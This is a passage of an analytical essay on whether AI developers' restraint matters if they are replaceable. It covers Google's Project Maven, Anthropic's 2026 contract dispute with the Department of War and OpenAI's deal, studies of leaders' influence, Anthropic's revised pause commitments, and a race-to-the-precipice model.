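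Little is public about the terms on which Anduril and Palantir worked. Both sell largely to armed forces and other government agencies, so their staff were less likely to object to the work than Google's were. The protesters had no reason to expect these firms to set stricter limits than Google when they took over.

The most visible difference was at Google itself, which published principles promising not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. It left that promise in place for more than six years before dropping it, and in 2026 it signed a new Pentagon AI contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, thinks employees who oppose the new contract have much less leverage than their predecessors had in 2018.

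All this fits premise 2 but is only weak evidence for it, because nobody knows what Google would have done under a renewed contract. Google might have given the Pentagon better image recognition sooner, which could have meant more strikes or fewer mistaken ones. It might also have used its position to ask for limits. Comparing Maven before and after 2019 doesn't help much, since image recognition was improving quickly everywhere.

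### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Department of War

The contract terms are much better documented in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

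Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's capabilities but said that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Hegseth wouldn't have needed to compel Anthropic if he could easily have bought the same thing elsewhere, so he may have been less sure of his other vendors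 than he sounded.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's stand earlier that day, and that OpenAI said it had obtained limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic.

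OpenAI published some of the contract's language on 28 February, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its staff publicly questioned the deal, and according to The Decoder some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI might enable legal surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI published additional clauses. According to Axios, Altman admitted that the hurried deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

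| | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's agreement, 28 February | OpenAI's additions, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with specific prohibitions | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as existing legal authorities define it | No intentional surveillance of Americans inside the country, including with personal data bought commercially |
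| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI will not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control | No change |
| Intelligence agencies | Some intelligence work permitted | No separate rule | The department affirms that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
| Enforcement | By contract only, since Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude | OpenAI hosts the model, runs its own safety filters and has cleared staff involved | No change |

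OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's. It applies only where other rules already require human control, and the Pentagon directive it cites calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI relies more on keeping the model in the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on board. Cloud-only access seems a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less of one for software that selects targets from a command centre.

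On surveillance, the amended agreement comes close to what Anthropic wanted. A government can lawfully buy location records and other personal data from brokers, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of millions of people. The new clause covers such purchases but forbids only intentional or deliberate surveillance, so the parties could still disagree about Americans whose data the system collects while targeting someone else. The Intercept (2026) criticised OpenAI's terms as vague and thought its shifting public statements raised further doubts. However, OpenAI can monitor what its model is doing, whereas Anthropic had only a promise. The two sides had reportedly not yet signed the revised text when SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) appeared on 3 March.

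To test premise 2, we have to compare OpenAI's terms with what Anthropic would have signed if it had given in, which was permission for all lawful uses with neither exception. OpenAI's amended agreement seems somewhat better than that, at least on paper, though worse on weapons than Anthropic wanted.

It is much harder to say why. Anthropic's refusal may have improved OpenAI's terms by making people read OpenAI's contract closely enough to demand changes. OpenAI says it had its own red lines, which other labs largely share, so it might have asked for similar terms anyway. The department may also have been willing to give a company it liked what it had denied to one that annoyed it. Some evidence supports this last explanation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote "I think we are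 very close here".

OpenAI had signed within hours, but replacing Claude took months. Trump's order gave the department six months to phase it out, and Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon intended to finish by 30 September. Meanwhile, the military used Claude in the war with Iran, according to TechSpot.

### The customer picks the replacement

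Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract permit "any lawful use", so any company hoping to replace Anthropic knew what the department wanted. The department could keep asking until one agreed. A customer can probably find a willing company even if each one is likely to refuse. For example, if four companies could do a job and each had a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

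One reason to expect premise 2 to hold more often for contracts than for other kinds of restraint is that a buyer looks for the most willing supplier, who is likely to be less scrupulous than the average rival. When a developer postpones a training run, no buyer picks a less scrupulous replacement. Its rivals carry on with their existing safeguards, some of which may be better than the developer's own.

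OpenAI's amendment shows that the most willing supplier can still win concessions if the buyer is in a hurry. The department had just cut off a supplier whose model it was using in classified work, and few companies could offer anything comparable. The department would have had more bargaining power with ten such companies to choose from, and less if OpenAI and Google had both insisted on Anthropic's two exceptions.

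### The courts

The litigation concerns the government's punishment of Anthropic more than its choice of supplier. Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the designation broke the procurement law Hegseth had invoked. She noted that the department remained free to choose another vendor. Michael responded that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

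He could say so because Anthropic was challenging a separate determination, under a 2018 law, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 25 September that court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

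The outcome may affect how future replacements choose. Trade associations told Judge Lin that government contractors feared similar treatment. Some suppliers will refuse a term if they risk losing only that contract, but fewer will if they also risk losing their other customers. In that case, the next replacement will probably accept more than OpenAI did.

Neither Maven nor Anthropic's dispute has a control, such as a comparable case in which the company said yes. Both are also unusual because they became public. When a company quietly refuses a request and the customer drops the idea, there is no replacement to write about. Well-known refusals may therefore make companies look more replaceable than they are.

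### Leaders who died in office

Amodei and Altman dealt with the same customer in the same week and made different decisions. Someone else in either job might have decided differently from both. Researchers have better evidence about how replaceable leaders are than about refused contracts, because leaders sometimes die in office at times unrelated to how well things are going.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this idea in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They studied 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because such deaths are much closer to random than other changes of leader. They left out leaders who lost elections or coups, because a bad economy often causes those changes and might have recovered anyway.

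For each death, they compared the country's economic growth in the years before and after. They then tested whether growth changed by more, in either direction, than it normally does from one period to the next. If every successor were a perfect substitute, the changes around a death would be no larger than usual. Averaging the changes would have been misleading, because a good leader's death may lower growth while a bad leader's death raises it, and the two would cancel out.

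Jones and Olken estimated that a national leader one standard deviation better than average raises economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make an economy about 16% larger after a decade. They found no clear effect in democracies but a strong one in autocracies, where few people can stop the leader. China's growth, for example, rose sharply after Mao died in 1976.

Democratic leaders may still affect things other than growth, such as whether their country goes to war. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) uses an even better control, comparing assassinations of leaders with serious attempts that failed, on the assumption that luck often decides whether a bullet hits. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. This result is more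 relevant to lock-in than the one on growth, because it suggests that one person's survival can decide whether a political system lasts.

### Chief executives who fell ill

Company leaders are also sometimes absent for reasons unrelated to performance. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched the hospital records of Danish chief executives with their companies' accounts. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effect was larger in growing firms, in family-controlled firms and in industries that depend on skilled staff, a description that fits AI developers quite well. Other senior managers' hospital stays had no similar effect.

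The study has an advantage over studies of deaths, because the leader usually comes back and the company doesn't change in other ways. But for the same reason, it measures what a company loses while its leader is away, not what it would lose if a competent successor took over. A company might do badly during a two-week absence but do well under a new leader.

Profits are also a poor guide to the decisions that matter here, because two chief executives could earn the same return and disagree about whether to permit domestic surveillance. The Danish results show that chief executives can affect what their companies do, but not how much two candidates for the job would differ in their views on AI safety.

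### Filtered and unfiltered leaders

In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda argues that most organisations choose leaders through a long process he calls filtration. They watch candidates for years in progressively more senior jobs and drop the ones who seem reckless, eccentric or hard to work with. The finalists are much alike, so it makes little difference which of them gets the job. He calls leaders chosen this way filtered.

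Unfiltered leaders reach the top quickly or from outside, before anyone has had much chance to assess them. They are more likely to do something no other candidate would have done. Mukunda's best-known example is Abraham Lincoln, who had served one term in Congress when he beat William Seward, a senator and former governor, for the Republican nomination in 1860. Seward, the filtered candidate, became Lincoln's secretary of state and urged him to give up Fort Sumter and confront Spain and France in the hope of reuniting the country. As president, Seward might have handled secession very differently.

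Mukunda tested the theory on American presidents. He grouped them by their experience in high office and compared the groups' positions in historians' rankings. The unfiltered presidents tended to be near the top or the bottom, with the filtered ones closer to the middle. But the sample is small, and historians may rank presidents partly by how much change they brought about, which would favour the theory. The theory also predicts only that unfiltered leaders will be unusual, so an irreplaceable leader may be unusually bad.

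Sundar Pichai joined Google in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015. Satya Nadella had worked at Microsoft for more than two decades when it made him chief executive in 2014. Both are filtered leaders. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk co-founded their AI companies, and Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta. No established organisation assessed any of them for twenty years before choosing them to run a frontier developer. If the theory holds for companies, these founders should be harder to replace than most chief executives.

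The founders of frontier AI developers may be alike in their willingness to race, even if they differ on military contracts or on how much to publish. Investors, customers and recruits abandon most start-ups, and a founder who thought it wrong to compete would probably have given up before reaching the frontier. The founders also come from a small circle. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei led research there before leaving to start Anthropic.

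Founders also differ in how much power they hold. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so its other shareholders can't outvote him. His position is closer to that of Jones and Olken's autocrats than to a democratic leader's. Altman has never had such control at OpenAI, and in 2023 its directors tried to replace him.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Reuters reported that the directors had also approached Amodei about taking over and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he had declined.

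Shear had said publicly that year that he favoured slowing AI development considerably, so he would plausibly have run the company differently had he stayed. But on 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. By the night of 21 November, the board had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

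Because Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's whole staff, the dismissal would have done little to change how OpenAI's researchers used their skills. If the board had stood firm, much the same people would have done much the same work at Microsoft, under the leader the board had removed. The directors had lawful authority over OpenAI but not over Microsoft.

Employees had reasons to support Altman besides his talents, so their support doesn't show that those talents made him irreplaceable. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many were angry that the board had explained so little. The directors might have succeeded if they had published a detailed case against him, prepared a successor whom the staff trusted and won Microsoft's support beforehand. The episode shows that Altman was very hard to remove in the way the board tried that weekend,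 but it is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI's conduct would have changed over several years under Shear.

### Changing a leader's mind

Someone who persuades a leader doesn't have to overcome this kind of resistance, because the leader stays in place. Staff who were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft would probably have accepted a fairly large policy change from him at OpenAI. A new chief executive with the same policy would have had to win their trust first.

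Replacing a company's leader makes a difference only if the successor would choose differently, but persuading the leader makes a difference if the leader then chooses differently. What a successor would do matters in that case only if the leader loses the job because of the change. If two candidates are exactly alike, swapping them achieves nothing, but the same argument might still persuade either of them.

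It therefore matters why a leader is replaceable. Jones and Olken explain their results by arguing that democratic leaders affect growth less because other people and institutions constrain them. Those constraints also limit a leader whom somebody has persuaded. In Mukunda's theory, filtered leaders make little difference because the selection process has made the candidates similar, but a filtered leader may still have a lot of freedom once in the job. Mikhail Gorbachev spent three decades rising through the Soviet Communist Party, which filtered its leaders as thoroughly as any organization, and then changed the country more than anyone expected.

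The people who select a leader may try to undo that leader's change of course. Senior Soviet officials attempted a coup against Gorbachev in 1991. A chief executive who came to favour a long pause might similarly lose the support of investors or staff. Someone in Zuckerberg's position is less likely to be dismissed, so he could act on a change of mind more safely. He may also be harder to persuade, because nobody can threaten his job.

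Both companies that took on military work changed their policies under the same leaders. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms within three days of publishing them, with Altman still in charge. At Google, the staff's protest in 2018 changed the company's policy. Pichai was chief executive when Google gave up Project Maven, when it dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance, and when it signed its new Pentagon contract in 2026.

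## Whether a developer that holds back loses its position

A leader who becomes more cautious may keep the job while the company falls behind. Premise 3 of the replaceability argument is that a developer that accepts costly restraint loses its position, so its better choices stop mattering. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to stop development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models.

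### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made the promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. The policy defined AI safety levels, with stricter precautions for more capable models. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to take the precautions required for them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

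Two other provisions dealt with competition. Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and its partners would keep access to existing models during the pause. A footnote said that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

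Later versions widened the exception. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

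Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

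| Version | When Anthropic promised to stop | How rivals could change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its precautions fell short of what its models required | Only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Until it had the security its models required | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | In two situations, both of which depend on its rivals | It will delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have contained the risk and it has not |

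Both situations in version 3.0 involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as AI that could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has contained the risk or lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained it at least as well.

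Anthropic would lose little by stopping in either situation. The policy requires no delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. But other American developers were only a few months behind, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that none of them would soon reach that threshold too. Its promise to delay while ahead therefore probably did not apply.

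In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Its six-week delay in pretraining that winter was one such voluntary pause.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Amodei and the board unanimously approved version 3.0. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME. Futurism quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also said that if Anthropic stopped when it was adding no risk beyond what others were already creating, it would probably lose its relevance.

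That last claim goes well beyond premise 3, and it is doubtful. Suppose five companies each have a dangerous model, and thieves have a 10% chance of stealing each one. The chance that they steal at least one is 41%. If a sixth company builds such a model, the chance rises to 47%, so the sixth company adds less risk than the first did but still adds some.

### Criticism of the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise, but he still thinks it broke a commitment that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, concedes that the company and many of its staff made the promises sound firmer than they were, and that the policy played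 some part in recruiting people who worried about safety.

Anthropic therefore benefited from its promise from the start, while the main disadvantage would have come only if the promise had forced it to pause. Because that never happened, Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2026 shows that a company can prosper after promising to pause, but not whether it would still prosper if it had to do so.

Mowshowitz also fears that Anthropic will use a worse rival to excuse almost any risk. Under the earlier exception, a rival had to reach the dangerous threshold first, or be about to, and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk had to be small. Now Anthropic may reach it first. Habryka agrees that Anthropic should be held accountable for breaking its word, but he calls the old policy unworkable. He wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but not because of its promise,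 which he thinks it should never have made.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, are more sympathetic. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer an open retreat from the promise to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exception, but that would have given it a reason to call its added risk small even when it wasn't. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

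But they object that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. If acting alone would do any company too much harm, they say, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. They add that it could have made more unconditional promises with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the deployment of very capable models.

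### The case against a pause by one company

Anthropic returned to the subject in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They describe how much of the company's research its models now do, and warn that AI may eventually design its own successors. They want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expect that Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

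They think much less of a pause by a single lab. It could begin immediately, but it "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation they consider necessary. They also say that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly carried on during a joint pause could take the lead.

A new front-runner makes things worse only if it is less careful than the old one, so this argument depends on premise 2 as well as premise 3. It also assumes that a lone pause would not prompt much deliberation, an assumption Williams and Freund doubt. But Favaro and Clark's evidence suggests that a developer that pauses alone falls further behind than it used to, because rivals get further in the same time when AI speeds up their research.

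### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this kind of race. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

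Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins safely if e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that A has a capability of 0.7 and B has 0.5, that both know this, and that e is 0.5. B can overtake A only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below A's. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth just under 0.4 to B, and letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so B overtakes. If A chooses 0.4, B would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to B, and letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so B has nothing to gain by overtaking.

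A therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4 and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. If e were 0.25 instead of 0.5, A could choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

Now suppose that somebody persuades A to insist on complete safety. B then wins, and can do so with a safety level of just under 0.8 because A is no longer competing hard. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%, even though A has lost its position. But if a third team, C, has a capability of 0.4, B leads it by only 0.1. B's safety level can then be only 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Anthropic's warning about the developers with the weakest protections fits the three-team race but not the two-team race.

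Adding teams can increase the risk in another way. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams each choose complete safety, but four teams each choose 0.5. In a larger field, a team is less likely to win, so its precautions are less likely to matter, but cutting them improves its chances by as much as before. A higher μ makes teams more careful, because differences in skill then matter more than differences in caution.

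In *Racing to the precipice*, teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, a result described as surprising in the abstract. In the two-team example, complete ignorance of capabilities leads to complete safety. If both teams' capabilities are public, the winner's safety level averages only about 0.58, because the teams are often nearly equal in capability. Frontier developers have plenty of this information, since they can test each other's products on the day of release.

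Holding back puts a team at a disadvantage in this model because of three assumptions: every precaution slows a team down, only the first team to finish matters, and teams can't make binding agreements with each other. In practice, a precaution sometimes makes up for the delay it causes, for example when customers prefer a reliable AI system. A developer that slips from first to second may also still be able to catch up. But the model leaves out revenue, and a real company that slows down may lose the sales that would have funded its next system, and so fall further behind than it would in the model.

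### What restraint has cost so far

The clearest example of a delay that hurt a developer's position is from 2022. Anthropic had a working version of Claude that summer but, as TIME later reported, kept it from the public partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and within a year it had about 100 million weekly users. Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023, and for years it had far fewer ordinary users than OpenAI.

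Claude might have done no better if it had come out first, but the delay probably lost Anthropic a great deal of business, including much of the consumer market. Anthropic still kept its place at the frontier. It sold mostly to businesses and programmers, and its models went on to match or beat OpenAI's on many tests.

Anthropic has since accepted several other disadvantages. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) describes the cost of doing this alone as reasonable. In 2026 it lost federal customers by refusing the Department of War's terms, and it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

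None of this stopped the company from growing. Fortune (2026) put its value at almost $1 trillion in June. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Raising money on that scale allows the company to buy a lot of computing power.

The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December, four days after Amodei announced the six-week delay, they were about 45% above the offer price. Investors evidently did not panic over the delay. A few days of trading cannot show much more than that, because other news was also moving the price, including reports that OpenAI's revenue growth had stalled.

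The evidence on staff is mixed. Anthropic's reputation for caution helped it recruit, but Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh all left with doubts about whether the company, or the industry, was being careful enough. A developer can lose staff by holding back too little as well as too much.

None of this shows that restraint cost Anthropic nothing, because it might have grown more without it. If Anthropic would otherwise have been worth $2 trillion in November, restraint cost it $250 billion, even though its value had risen by about three-quarters since June. Investors were also putting money into the whole industry, and Claude's skill at programming would have attracted customers whatever Anthropic did about weapons or surveillance.

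Success may also have made the restraint possible. A company with plenty of customers can afford to turn one down. A struggling company might accept the same contract, or refuse it, go out of business, and no longer be counted among the frontier developers. Looking only at the companies that survived therefore makes restraint look less risky than it is. A fairer test would need something like the Danish hospital records, but nobody has comparable data on AI companies that held back.

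### Cheap and expensive changes

A developer can also lose sales without losing its ability to influence events. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic's researchers had the model while most customers did not, so withholding it from sale cost the company revenue without slowing its research much. Halting training or delaying researchers' access to a new model affects the research directly.

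The table ranks some possible changes by how much they would probably set a developer back. The ranking is based on judgement, not measurement.

| Change | Main cost | Likely loss of position |
|---|---|---|
| Different instructions for how a model should behave | Staff time and some retraining | Very small |
| Filters against help with weapons | Computing power, and harmless requests blocked by mistake | Small |
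| Keeping a finished model off the market for a few months | Sales | Moderate, and smaller if researchers can use the model |
| Waiting two months before using each new model for research | Slower progress on every later model | Large if rivals don't wait |
| Halting research and training for a year | A year of progress, then revenue and staff | Probably the whole lead |

Developers can make the changes near the top without worrying much about being displaced. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, persuading a developer to take more care did good as long as its chance of being decisive fell by less than a fifth. Rewriting the rules on how a model handles a user's request to seize power illegally would reduce that chance by far less, because very few customers would leave and no rival would gain months of research. A year-long halt might eliminate the developer's chance entirely.

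Some changes that look inexpensive are not. For example, a new instruction that makes a model refuse ordinary programming work could quickly drive away customers. Some safeguards are also beyond what any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

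How much a developer loses by halting also depends on how long it halts. If the halt is shorter than its lead, the developer may stay in first place. This is one reason why a long unilateral pause is much harder to defend than a short one, and why a company might reasonably agree to a short pause but refuse a long one.

A company can lose less from a pause by preparing for one. Anthropic sensibly pledged in 2023 to arrange its finances for a pause, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy contains no such pledge. Since then, the company has also taken on public shareholders, who paid a price that assumes rapid growth. If a long pause would now be ruinous, that is partly a result of Anthropic's own decisions.

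### A judge in its own case

A developer that says it must keep going has an interest in believing it. Its executives and many of its employees own shares, and the belief lets them keep doing well-paid work they enjoy. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who argues that a company can never decide to leave the race once it has decided that its participation makes the race better.

Some critics also distrust Anthropic's calls for restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that *When AI builds itself* appeared days after Anthropic reportedly filed to go public. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE called it strategic marketing, meant to show investors how advanced Anthropic was. Scientific American described the appeal as politically fraught because it came from one of the leaders of the race.

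If critics would call Anthropic self-interested whether it paused, refused to pause or asked everyone to pause together, the charge doesn't help us decide which of these is right. A self-interested claim can also be true. People with different interests, including the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, have reached similar conclusions about unilateral pauses. Semafor reports that the head of Google DeepMind, who has much the same interest as Amodei, also suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

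The charge does give outsiders a reason to correct for bias. A developer is likely to overestimate both how much better it is than its rivals and how much caution would set it back. Suppose a safeguard would reduce its chance of being decisive by 10%, but it estimates 30%. If the safeguard does more good than harm whenever the reduction is below 20%, the developer will reject a safeguard it should have adopted, while sincerely believing that it acted responsibly.

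Anthropic seems to have recognised the temptation in 2023, when it had much less money at stake. It refused to count other companies' dangerous models in its favour, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Version 3.0 permits that comparison. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees its mission, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to encourage regulation.

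These checks are fairly weak. The board approved the new policy, so it is unlikely to oppose the reasoning behind it. Anthropic must seek an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits a lot of important information. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request one at other times. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will mostly be evaluating its own work.

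A developer could provide a stronger check by stating in advance what would persuade it to stop alone, and how much market share or research time it would accept losing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said he keeps a document describing when he would favour a unilateral pause. If Anthropic published something similar, outsiders could compare it with what the company did when those circumstances arose.

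## Whether one developer's conduct changes its rivals

If a developer published the conditions under which it would stop, its rivals could read them and might change their plans. Premise 4 of the replaceability argument is that a developer's example does not improve its rivals' conduct. In the earlier calculation, the benefit of persuading a developer nearly doubled when its rivals improved only a fifth as much as it did. A developer's example can also do harm, since its rivals may hurry if it does.

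### The race to the top

Amodei hopes to improve the conduct of Anthropic's competitors through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes other companies to adopt it. He thinks a company that works this way can make the total risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist. He distinguishes this approach from trying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

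A developer can spread good practice by publishing it. In December 2022, for example, Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that trains a model partly on an AI's judgements of whether its answers follow a written set of principles. Any rival could use it without paying to invent it. But some safeguards are expensive to run even after they are published. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks its most capable models as they produce each token (a word or part of a word) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing at about 20%. A rival has much less reason to copy this monitoring than to copy a method that makes its product more pleasant to use.

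Amodei relies most on competition for staff, so he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that other companies almost always take more interest in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

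This is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and a company that keeps losing them over the same practice will notice. But Amodei doesn't name the practices, so outsiders can't check whether the interested companies later adopted them. A company might also do just enough to satisfy recruits, who see less of its conduct than its staff do.

Companies also copy each other's speed. When one releases a better product, the others lose customers until they match it. Amodei admits that this creates a tension for Anthropic, because a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' conduct, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the earlier model, a company's lead strengthens both the good and the bad influences on m, the improvement in its rivals. Amodei defends Anthropic's record by pointing out that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. Those sacrifices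 are evidence of its sincerity, but not of how its rivals responded.

### How safety frameworks spread

Company safety frameworks are a better test because we can date them. The other large American developers had published similar frameworks within 18 months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
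| October 2023 | Leading developers describe their safety policies at the British government's request |
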